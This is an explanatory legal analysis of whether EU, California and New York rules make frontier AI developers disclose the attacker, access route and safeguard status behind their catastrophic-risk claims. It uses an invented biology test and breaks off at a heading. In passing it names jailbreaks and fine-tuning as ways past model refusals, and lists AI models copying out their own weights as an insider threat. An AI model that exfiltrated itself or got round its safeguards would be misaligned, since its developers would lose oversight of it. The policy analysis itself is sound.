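# Legal requirements to disclose assumptions in frontier model risk reports

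## What must a risk claim state before a reader can judge it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Developers test these models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. A risk report is any document in which a developer reports its conclusions from that assessment. Developers at first published these documents voluntarily, often on the day a model launched, under names such as "model card" or "system card". The AI company Anthropic now writes a system card for each new model and a longer Risk Report that it expects to issue every three to six months. Its February 2026 Risk Report covers the company's security controls and deployment safeguards as well as its models' abilities.

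The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since turned parts of this practice into legal duties. A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the AI Act's requirements.

Nobody can check the verdict of a risk report without the premises behind it, yet most readers take away only the verdict, such as that the risk is "low" or that the model gives "no meaningful help". In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that claim. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* summarises Anthropic's case and concludes that the report did not adequately support the claim. METR could reach this conclusion because it had Anthropic's argument to examine, along with non-public material that Anthropic had shared.

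### Attacker, access and safeguards

For misuse risks, the most important assumptions are who the attacker is, how they access the model, and whether the safeguards were working. Changing any of these can change the conclusion about the same model.

The assumed attacker is the person or group that the developer supposes will misuse or steal the model, with their skill, money and time. It might be a novice, a trained biologist with a laboratory, or a state weapons programme. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and its specimen text shows that a usable description can be short. The attackers in that text are a small group with at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000, who are trying to make one of the pathogens or toxins that the US government controls most tightly. According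 to the text, specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people, so a model that gave them PhD-level advice on it in an accessible form would be a concern. The same advice would be much less useful to someone who already has the PhD, so a claim about "meaningful help" is incomplete unless the developer states who would be helped.

Access conditions cover how the attacker reaches the model and what tools and computing power they can use. The attacker may type into the public app or connect their own software through a programming interface. They may also run a downloaded or stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, to make it refuse less often. One of the opening principles in the European Commission's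 *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, is that an assessment should consider the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these can change how well the safeguards work.

Safeguard status is whether refusals, filters, monitoring and user vetting were on, off or bypassed when the developer assessed the model. To test with safeguards off, a developer can use a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Results can differ greatly between tests with safeguards on and off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology test run through the public app would have revealed very little about the model's own abilities, because the block would have stopped most of the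 queries.

Safeguards can also apply to some users but not others. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations, which numbered 133 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. During those eleven months, a claim that the models ran behind biological filters needed to state whose conversations the filters covered.

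Developers are tempted to test a model only with its safeguards on. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier criticism that such results make a model look less dangerous than it may prove once someone gets around the safeguards. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the safeguards suppressed it, or that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the work of drawing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools, computing time or fine-tuning. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues therefore calls on developers to name the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the type of attacker.

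### The sample claim

In an invented example, a developer writes in its risk report that its new model "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". The developer bases this claim on two tests that use the same set of tasks.

| | Novice test | Biologist test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Person with no laboratory training | Trained biologist |
| Access conditions | Public app | Helpful-only version with search tools |
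| Safeguard status | Filters on | Off |
| Tasks completed | 8% | 41% |

The developer's sentence fits the novice test fairly well but looks doubtful against the biologist test, because 41% is about five times 8%. The wording would be the same for either test, so a reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether the developer considered the 41% and found it tolerable, judged it irrelevant to the product on sale, or never ran the biologist test.

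The two figures concern different risks. The novice test bears on what an unskilled member of the public can do with the app on launch day. The biologist test bears on what happens if a skilled person steals the weights, finds a reliable way past the filters or works inside the company. A developer could honestly rely on the novice test alone if it claimed only that, with filters on, the public app gives people without laboratory training no meaningful help. This narrower claim takes a dozen more words, but it lets the reader see which risks the test leaves open.

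Even the full table doesn't show how much of the 33-point difference comes from each of the three assumptions, because the biologist's training, the search tools and the safeguards all change between its columns. A third test, with the biologist using the public app with its filters on, would help. If the score fell to 10%, the app's restrictions would account for most of the difference, and the main question would be how strong they are. If it stayed near 40%, the restrictions would barely reduce a skilled user's score.

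Before agreeing or disagreeing, a reader would also want a baseline and a threshold, with the threshold preferably fixed by the developer in advance. If the biologist completes 39% of the tasks with an ordinary search engine and no model, then a score of 41% with the model means it hardly helped, and the developer's claim passes the harder test. In a specimen passage by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer states beforehand that a score under 60%, the level of a human novice on that test, would count as strong evidence that the dangerous ability is absent. Thresholds can change between reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 Risk Report, the blogger thezvi (2026) observed that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel biological weapons to cover only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and no longer other ways a model might help.

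A reader needs the three assumptions to judge a claim, but they are not enough. A report could meet all 28 criteria in the standard from McCaslin and colleagues and still rest on a badly designed test, because the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the testing. The assumptions still come first, because without them a reader does not know which baseline or threshold to ask for.

### The three instruments

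McCaslin and colleagues offer their reporting standard as a voluntary template for developers. The three legal instruments differ in how binding they are, whom they cover and what they call a risk report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the EU rules and SB 53 among the first laws meant to make risk management more transparent and standardised, and says it is too early to tell what effect they will have.

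The EU AI Act is binding, and its *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when they place a model on the market. Under the Act, developers that don't sign must show the European Commission another adequate means of complying. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in July 2025 that Meta had declined to sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according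 to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 is a statute, so developers within its scope cannot opt out. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Every such developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Only a large frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must include summaries of its catastrophic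 risk assessments. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

New York's RAISE Act, also a statute, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law (Davis Polk, 2026). *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) now considers the two texts "substantially identical". They use the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same name, "transparency report". The act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It does not cover companies that only build products on another firm's model,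 as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. Comparisons from 2025 need care because they may describe earlier versions of the New York bill. The one in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for instance, describes a version that selected developers by their spending on computing.

### Four kinds of duty

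"The law requires developers to report their risks" can mean at least four things, and the sample claim helps to keep them apart.

Article 55 directly imposes a duty to assess risk, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The state laws impose this duty indirectly. They require a large developer to publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer's own document therefore determines much of what the duty requires. A duty only to assess would let the developer in the example run both tests and tell no one the results.

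A duty to document also requires the developer to keep a record. Article 55 requires a record of adversarial testing. Both states let developers redact what they publish, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, but developers must keep the redacted information for five years. The 41% figure would then be on file, but it wouldn't help outsiders until someone with the authority to request it did so.

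A duty to report to a regulator lets an official see the figure. The Code's Model Report goes to a regulator, and so does the internal-use summary, a confidential account of risks from a developer's own use of its models. Large developers must send that summary to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, from January 2027, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. An official who reads about both tests can question the developer's claim, but the public still sees only the claim.

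A duty to publish widens the audience for a disclosure but does not necessarily add information to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that signatories of the Code supply their frameworks to the AI Office, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs. CSET regretted that signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but even a statement as brief as "no meaningful help with biological weapons" is a summary.

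## Does the EU Code of Practice require developers to state their assumptions?

Developers that sign the Code must state most of their assumptions. They must tell the EU's AI Office how they expect people to use the model, how the risk differs with and without safeguards, and how they ran their tests. They must also name the kinds of thieves they are protecting the model's weights from, but no clause expressly requires them to say who they assume will misuse the model, or with what skill and money. Conclusions about biological weapons risk may depend on those assumptions about misuse.

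### What the AI Act itself requires

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, so the Act itself sets the binding minimum. Article 55(1) requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, including their sources, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. A developer can hardly assess the sources of a misuse risk without some assumption about who the attacker would be, but Article 55(1) does not require it to write that assumption down or disclose it.

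Article 53 of the EU AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists what it must contain. Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, along with the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

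Such a file would include much of the table behind the invented developer's sample claim of "no meaningful help with biological weapons". The helpful-only version is arguably an adaptation of the model, and the search tools are a software component. The biologist would appear only as a detail of the testing method. Annex XI does contain the word "assumptions", but in Section 1, where it refers to the design choices behind a model and its training.

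The AI Office normally has to request this documentation, whereas signatories send it their Model Reports without being asked. Measure 10.1 of the Code (measures are the numbered clauses under each commitment) requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and to hand them over on request. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs, reproduces a note in which the drafters state that this measure covers Section 2 of the annex.

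A developer that has not signed the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, under Article 53 of the EU AI Act for documentation and Article 55(2) for the risk duties. Neither article defines "adequate", but in practice the Commission is likely to compare the alternatives with the Code. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code informs this assessment. The AI Office sent developers its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as a sign that the office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

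Meta declined to sign the Code, so it does not have to produce a Model Report. It could argue that a different kind of assessment satisfies Article 55, and the Act does not expressly require it to compare risk with and without safeguards.

### Use and access

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Measures 7.1 to 7.5, under the seventh commitment, list what a Model Report must contain. Only one of these clauses, Measure 7.3(1)(b), contains the word "assumptions". It requires the signatory to explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how the model would be used and about the AI systems that would be built on it.

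The scope of this requirement depends on the word "used". On an everyday reading, the signatory has to explain what sort of product it had in mind, such as a public chat app or an agent that customers connect to their own laboratory software. The glossary defines use more broadly, as use by the signatory "or other actors", which includes a terrorist with a subscription. On this reading, a signatory that assumed attackers would reach the model only through the public app has to say so.

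The broader reading, in which assumptions about use include hostile use, seems better. Every signatory must assess four named risks, and three of them (weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) mostly involve people using the model for hostile ends. Assumptions that left out hostile use would be of little help in assessing those three.

Measure 7.1(3) requires the signatory to describe each version of the model that is on the market or in use, including how the versions differ in their risks and "mitigations", the Code's word for safeguards. Samwald and colleagues count models as separate versions if they are fine-tuned for different purposes or have different tools or mitigations, and their examples of mitigations include filters on a model's inputs and outputs. A signatory that leaves its biological filters off for contractors, as Anthropic did until April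 2026, would therefore have two versions in use and need to describe both.

Other parts of Measure 7.1 cover the access conditions. The signatory must describe the model's "affordances", which include the tools and computing power available to the model and how the developer distributes it. The signatory must also supply the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) and list the topics on which it intends the model to refuse.

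A signatory can describe a version without having tested it much. GovAI found that biological evaluations have largely focused on standard external deployment, and that other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, get less consistent attention. Measure 7.1(3) would require a signatory to mention such a programme and how it affects the risk, but the description will have little detail if nobody has measured that effect.

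### Safeguard status

The Code is most explicit about safeguards. Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) requires the Model Report to compare systemic risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited", so a developer cannot comply by reporting only results from tests run with filters on.

A signatory could still satisfy the clause with little detail. The clause requires a comparison of risks, not of test scores, and Measure 3.4 lets a signatory express a risk estimate in words. One of the Code's examples is "moderate". The comparison might therefore consist only of "moderate" with the safeguards and "high" without them, and readers would have to look to the test results for anything more precise.

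The term "fully elicited" is also somewhat imprecise. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances what a model does, so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to reach. This is not quite the same as turning the safeguards off. If a tester writes excellent prompts but the model still refuses half of them, the tester has done some elicitation without finding out what the model can do.

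Appendix 3, which sets the Code's evaluation rules, fills most of this gap. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation and gives fine-tuning as one method. Under Appendix 3.4, test teams must have adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must also have the engineering support to spot refusals that artificially lower a result. A developer that never built a helpful-only version would still have to get past the refusals, most obviously by fine-tuning.

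Under Measure 7.3(2), the signatory must describe all its safety mitigations, their limitations, and how they meet the Measure 5.1 standard of holding up well enough against people trying to defeat them. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the verdict depends on a particular safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the signatory must test it, including against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks.

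The resulting descriptions may be hard to compare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. Even if two signatories described their filters in full, an official might be unable to tell whose were stronger.

### How the developer tested the model

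Measure 7.3(1)(e) is the most demanding provision for signatories. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with a description of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. It must also show how the scores compare with human baselines, where these apply, and how they differ between model versions and test settings. Because the report must include all relevant results, a developer may not report its lowest score and omit a much higher one.

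The signatory must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The samples let an official check some things without relying on the developer's summary. For example, if three of the five samples are refusals, a low score probably reflects the safeguards more than the model's knowledge.

Under Measure 7.3(1)(g), the signatory must also describe the access and resources it gave its testers. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. An official who learned that the testers had three days and no helpful-only version of the model would have good reason to discount a reassuring result. If outside evaluators took part, Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to supply any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluators took part,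 the signatory must justify their absence.

Another problem with the sample claim was that the attacker, the tools and the safeguards all changed between its two tests. The Code covers this too, though less firmly. Appendix 3.1 requires "internal validity", meaning results as accurate as the test setting allows. Samwald and colleagues suggest several ways to show it, including controlling for confounding variables and rerunning a test with one part changed, such as the strength of the prompts or the safeguards. A third test, with the biologist using the public app, would be such a rerun. But these methods are only examples, and a signatory could choose others.

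Two provisions loosen all of these requirements. Small and mid-sized companies may reduce the detail in their Model Reports to suit their capacity. One of the Code's recitals also makes the level of detail in reporting proportionate to the risk, and large companies can invoke this principle too.

### When the verdict stops holding

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. Under Measure 4.1, that margin must account for possibilities such as tests that failed to show the model's full ability, or someone circumventing or deactivating safeguards. Measure 7.2(2) also requires the signatory to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold".

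The Code comes closest to a general duty to state assumptions where it requires developers to state the conditions under which their justification would fail. These conditions are more or less assumptions in negative form. A developer whose justification relied on the filters in its public app would have to write that it fails if someone publishes a reliable way past them, or if the weights leak. If one of the conditions comes about and materially undermines the justification, Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update its Model Report. Giving the model new tools or more computing power to run on can trigger an update in the same way. For its most capable models, a signatory must send an update at least every six months anyway, with a few exceptions.

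The weakness is the phrase "no longer", which suits a premise that is true at launch and may fail later, such as the security of the weights, but not one that was doubtful from the start. For example, if a developer considered only novices, its reasoning doesn't cover trained biologists. But because trained biologists already exist, the developer would be unlikely to list "a biologist uses the model" among the future events that could undermine its reasoning.

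### Thieves and misusers

The Code treats the person who steals a model quite differently from the person who misuses it.

For theft, Measure 6.1 requires signatories to set a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors their security should stop. These must include "non-state external threats", insiders, and any other actors the signatory expects. Measure 7.3(3) requires the Model Report to describe the Goal. Samwald and colleagues describe the external actors as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on a single operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no existing access to the company. The insiders range from disgruntled employees and industrial spies to AI models that copy out their own weights.

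An official who reads a Security Goal therefore knows what the developer means by "secure". If the Goal covers only the ten professionals and the insiders, the developer is not claiming to be secure against a state intelligence service with a hundred people, and the official can ask why.

This duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already available for download, and it ends once the developer publishes the model's weights. Theft is then no longer a threat, so the only attackers left to describe are those who misuse the model.

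For misuse, the Code has no counterpart to the ten professionals. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The scenarios come from Measure 2.2, a single sentence that requires scenarios for each risk to be "appropriate", including in their number and level of detail. One signatory might write four pages about a small group of chemistry graduates with a rented workshop and a year to spend, while another might write only that malicious actors could seek to cause mass harm.

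Testers must match only an attacker's elicitation ability, which is skill at getting answers out of a model through prompts, tools or fine-tuning. This does not include money for equipment, access to a laboratory or the experience to notice that an experiment has gone wrong, which largely determine whether a good answer leads to a weapon. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues describes an example attacker with an undergraduate degree and $15,000. The Code does not require signatories to be that specific about misuse.

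Appendix 1.3 lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must consider such sources when they identify risks, but the appendix does not require a separate entry for each one in the Model Report.

### Does the Code imply a duty to name the misuse attacker?

If no clause states the duty outright, several clauses together might still imply it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how one could make such an argument. It concerns a different commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, but its method applies to any part of the Code. The interpreter looks at the ordinary meaning of the words, then at the surrounding text and related law, then at the purpose. The interpreter also considers two general principles of EU law, proportionality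 and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have practical effect).

The Code's wording gives some support for requiring developers to state their assumptions. Measure 7.3(1) requires a description of the results of the signatory's risk identification and analysis, and of "any information relevant to understanding them". It then lists particular items after the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a minimum. Readers can't understand a finding of "no meaningful help" without knowing which attacker the signatory assumed, so the signatory must describe that attacker even though the list doesn't mention it.

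The surrounding clauses give more support for a requirement to state assumptions. Measure 7.3(1)(c) requires signatories to describe the results of their risk modelling, which Samwald and colleagues define as specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. They note that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling". Measure 3.3 requires the modelling to build on the scenarios. Appendix 3.2 presupposes that a misuse scenario includes actors whose abilities a tester can match. Measure 7.3(1)(e) requires the signatory to describe how it elicited the model's capabilities under that appendix, which would be hard to do without saying whose abilities it matched.

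A recital commits signatories to reading the Code in light of its purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk. If a signatory did not have to disclose which misuse actors it assumed, the AI Office could not check from the Model Report whether the testers had matched those actors' capabilities, and that part of Appendix 3.2 would have little practical effect.

A lawyer for a signatory would point to Measure 6.1, which requires signatories to name the attacker for model theft. The Code also defines one such attacker, including its budget. It does neither for misuse, and the drafters presumably intended the difference. The lawyer could add that Measure 7.3(1)(c) covers the results of risk modelling, not all of its inputs, that Measure 2.2 leaves the detail of scenarios to the signatory's judgement, and that reporting need only be proportionate.

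Proportionality does not justify vagueness about biological weapons, which are among the gravest risks the Code covers. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a scenario too vague to test against is not appropriate. The contrast with Measure 6.1 is harder to dismiss, but it may only explain why the Code has no standard misuse attacker. One definition can serve for most people who steal weights because they face much the same task, whereas a novice trying to culture a pathogen has little in common with a gang attacking a power grid.

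A developer may not need to assume a particular attacker to test its model properly. If its engineers are better at elicitation than any plausible criminal, its tests satisfy Appendix 3.2 whoever the criminal is. But Measure 3.4 also requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The probability depends heavily on how many people could act on the model's answers, and the developer cannot estimate that number without deciding what kind of people to consider.

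The Code therefore probably requires a signatory to identify the kind of attacker, such as novices or trained biologists, in each misuse scenario it relies on. A duty to state the attacker's budget, equipment or available time is much harder to derive from the text. A signatory could cite the text to defend leaving out those details, but would struggle to defend leaving out the attacker altogether.

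### The sample claim in a Model Report

In the invented example, a novice using the filtered public app completed 8% of the tasks, and a biologist using a helpful-only version with search tools completed 41%. If the developer had signed the Code, its one-sentence claim would fall far short of a Model Report.

| Fact behind the claim | Main clause | Must the Model Report state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores, 8% and 41% | 7.3(1)(e) | Yes |
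| Filters on in one test and off in the other | 7.3(1)(d) and (e) | Yes |
| Public app in one test, search tools in the other | 7.3(1)(b) and (e) | Yes |
| Score with a search engine and no model | 7.3(1)(e) | Probably, if the developer measured it |
| Training of the people who took the tests | 7.3(1)(e) | Yes, as part of how the tests ran |
| Kind of attacker the developer assumes | 7.3(1)(c), with 2.2 | Probably |
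| That attacker's money and time | None | Probably not |

The developer would also have to attach at least ten samples, five from each test, and explain why it found the risk acceptable given the 41% figure. It would already have a threshold, because Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in their frameworks.

Describing the people who took a test does not disclose what kind of attacker the developer assumes. A report may truthfully state that trained biologists completed 41% of the tasks but not reveal whether the developer expects biologists to attack, how many it expects, or whether it assumes they own a laboratory. The developer might have tested biologists because it fears an attack by such people, or only because they were easy to recruit.

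The problem is more serious if the developer never runs the biologist test. Suppose it writes only one biological scenario, in which the attacker is a novice. It gives novices the helpful-only version with search tools, and they complete 15% of the tasks. In its report, the developer compares 8% with 15%, names the attacker, describes the elicitation and attaches the samples. The report is accurate and omits no result, because the developer never ran the test that would have produced the 41%.

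The main obstacle to this manoeuvre is the Code's definition of biological risk, which includes both significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The first mainly concerns novices, but the second also covers people who could already do some harm without the model, and a novice-only scenario hardly addresses it. The AI Office could fairly tell the developer that its scenarios were not appropriate, but it would first have to notice what the report left out, which is harder than finding a fault in what the report contains.

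The developer chooses the scenario, runs the test and writes the report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. Verification would catch a false result but would do less about a test scenario that was too narrow.

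### Drafting history and later guidance

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. The final text of July 2025 has 10. Drafters can merge commitments without dropping their contents, so the lower number does not prove that the duties shrank.

The chairs included no key performance indicators in the third draft. These measurable targets might have fixed how many scenarios a signatory needs or what each one must specify. The chairs "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, and told stakeholders not to expect such indicators in the final version. The final Code likewise leaves much to what is "appropriate" and relies on the Model Report to show what the signatory decided. This works well for safeguards and test methods, where the reporting clauses are specific. It works less well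 for the misuse attacker, because the duty to write scenarios is open-ended and the clause on reporting them doesn't mention who is in them.

Guidance could close the gap without any change to the Code, but none published so far appears to do so. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the safety discussion covered how monitoring a model's use after release can inform risk assessment, and clauses that let a developer proceed because a competitor has released something unsafe. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions no template for Model Reports. METR (2025) released an unofficial template framework, free for anyone to use, that follows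 the Code and includes a part on what a Model Report should contain.

Signatories have only a single sentence, in Measure 2.2, on the attacker in a misuse scenario, but the AI Office has gone into detail on related subjects. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop where the office presented a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The office describes the report as its current views, which may change. The Commission's report on risk responsibility includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibilities inside a company. The office has also sought experts for a workshop on evaluations, through the Commission's *Call for participants*, so its thinking on testing is still developing.

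GovAI makes nine recommendations for biological risk, and one of its priorities is that developers report in a standardised format how much their models help with biological tasks. It argues that developers currently use such different methods, baselines and formats that their evaluations are difficult to compare. Developers could adopt some of the recommendations now to meet the Code's general terms. Others depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

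## Do California's and New York's laws require developers to state their assumptions?

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act explicitly requires developers to state who they assume will misuse a model, how that person would get access to it, or whether safeguards were on when they tested it. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and some of its assumptions will probably appear in those summaries or in its frontier AI framework. How many appear depends mostly on what the developer chose to write in the framework. The RAISE Act requires slightly more detail than SB 53 and gives a regulator the power to require more.

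### What a transparency report must contain

Section 22757.12(c) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets out the contents of a transparency report in two lists. Every frontier developer must publish seven items, none of which requires it to have assessed any risk: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

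A developer that is not "large" has no further duty. Size is measured by revenue, not money raised or spent, so a start-up with several billion dollars of investment and hardly any sales could release a frontier model and publish nothing about its dangers.

A large frontier developer must add "summaries" of four things:

1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its framework;
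2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
4. the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

None of these eleven items mentions attackers, routes of access or safeguards. The statute doesn't define "summary" or set a minimum level of detail. A developer may put everything in a system card, which then counts as its transparency report.

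### Clauses that might bring the assumptions in

The item on intended uses resembles the Code's clause on assumptions about use, but it is much narrower. The Code defines use to include what other actors do with a model, while intended uses exclude misuse, such as a customer building a weapon. A developer can therefore comply by listing "coding, research and general assistance" without stating what it assumes about attackers.

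Developers could disclose some safeguards under the item on restrictions. It most naturally covers terms of service, such as a ban on weapons work, but it could also cover technical blocks, such as the one that stopped almost all biology queries when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The restrictions must be "generally applicable", however, so a developer could describe a filter without mentioning that it exempts some users. Anthropic's biological filters, for example, exempted its contractors until April 2026.

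Access conditions get even less attention. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition covers chat apps, APIs and downloadable weights. No item requires the developer to specify which of these it offers or which ones its risk assessment assumed.

The best textual argument for more disclosure is that the statute lists assessments and results separately. Courts generally try to give every part of a statute some effect. If developers could report only their results, the entry on assessments would be redundant, so they must presumably also describe what they did. One could then argue that an account of a biological test hardly counts as a summary if it omits who took the test and which version of the model they used.

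The argument is probably only partly right. The sentence "We tested the model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens with questions written by specialists" also describes an assessment, but it mentions no attacker, access route or safeguard. Any summary omits some details, and the statute does not specifically require these.

The framework is more likely to contain the developer's assumptions. Section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer might set its threshold at "substantial help to a person with basic scientific training in making a known pathogen", which states the kind of attacker it assumes. Another developer might write "a high level of biological capability", which is also a threshold but doesn't specify an attacker.

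A staff summary for the California Legislature describes the transparency report as covering whether a model reached any of the developer's risk thresholds. The list of summaries in the enacted law does not include this wording, but whether the model reached the threshold is the most natural "result" of a threshold-based assessment. A reader who learned this from the transparency report could then look up the threshold in the developer's framework and find the assumed attacker there, if the developer had included one.

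Developers will probably disclose safeguards more reliably, because the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations in response to its assessments and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment. If the framework calls for filters on a particular model, the developer would summarise them among the "other steps" it took. But it could truthfully list its filters and report that the model stayed below the threshold without saying whether the filters were running when it measured the result.

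The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from theft by "internal or external parties", a phrase that covers everyone. Unlike the Code's Security Goal, this clause does not require developers to specify which attackers those practices are meant to stop.

Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, a voluntary promise in a framework can become a legal obligation. If a developer commits in its framework to testing a helpful-only version of its model and publishing the attacker assumed in each test, it breaks the law by leaving the attacker out. A developer that promises less has fewer ways to breach its framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises general.

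The developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel biological weapons could trigger this duty if the threshold is part of the framework and the change is material. The clause is useful because it makes a developer publicly justify changing an assumption, even though SB 53 does not require it to justify the assumption when first adopting it.

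A developer may not have to publish a new transparency report when it changes its safeguards. It must publish one when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and its framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. Filters usually run outside the model, so a developer that switched them off for a group of customers could say that it had not modified the model. Under the Code, however, the result would count as a separate version that the signatory must describe.

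Subdivision (d) also requires a large developer to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The assumptions behind such an assessment may differ sharply from those behind an assessment for a public launch. Staff might use helpful-only versions and tools that customers never get, and the danger might come from a disgruntled employee or from the model itself. The subdivision doesn't require the summary to state any of these assumptions, and the word "any" suggests that a developer that has done no assessment doesn't have to send a summary.

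### "Standardized, and objective" reporting

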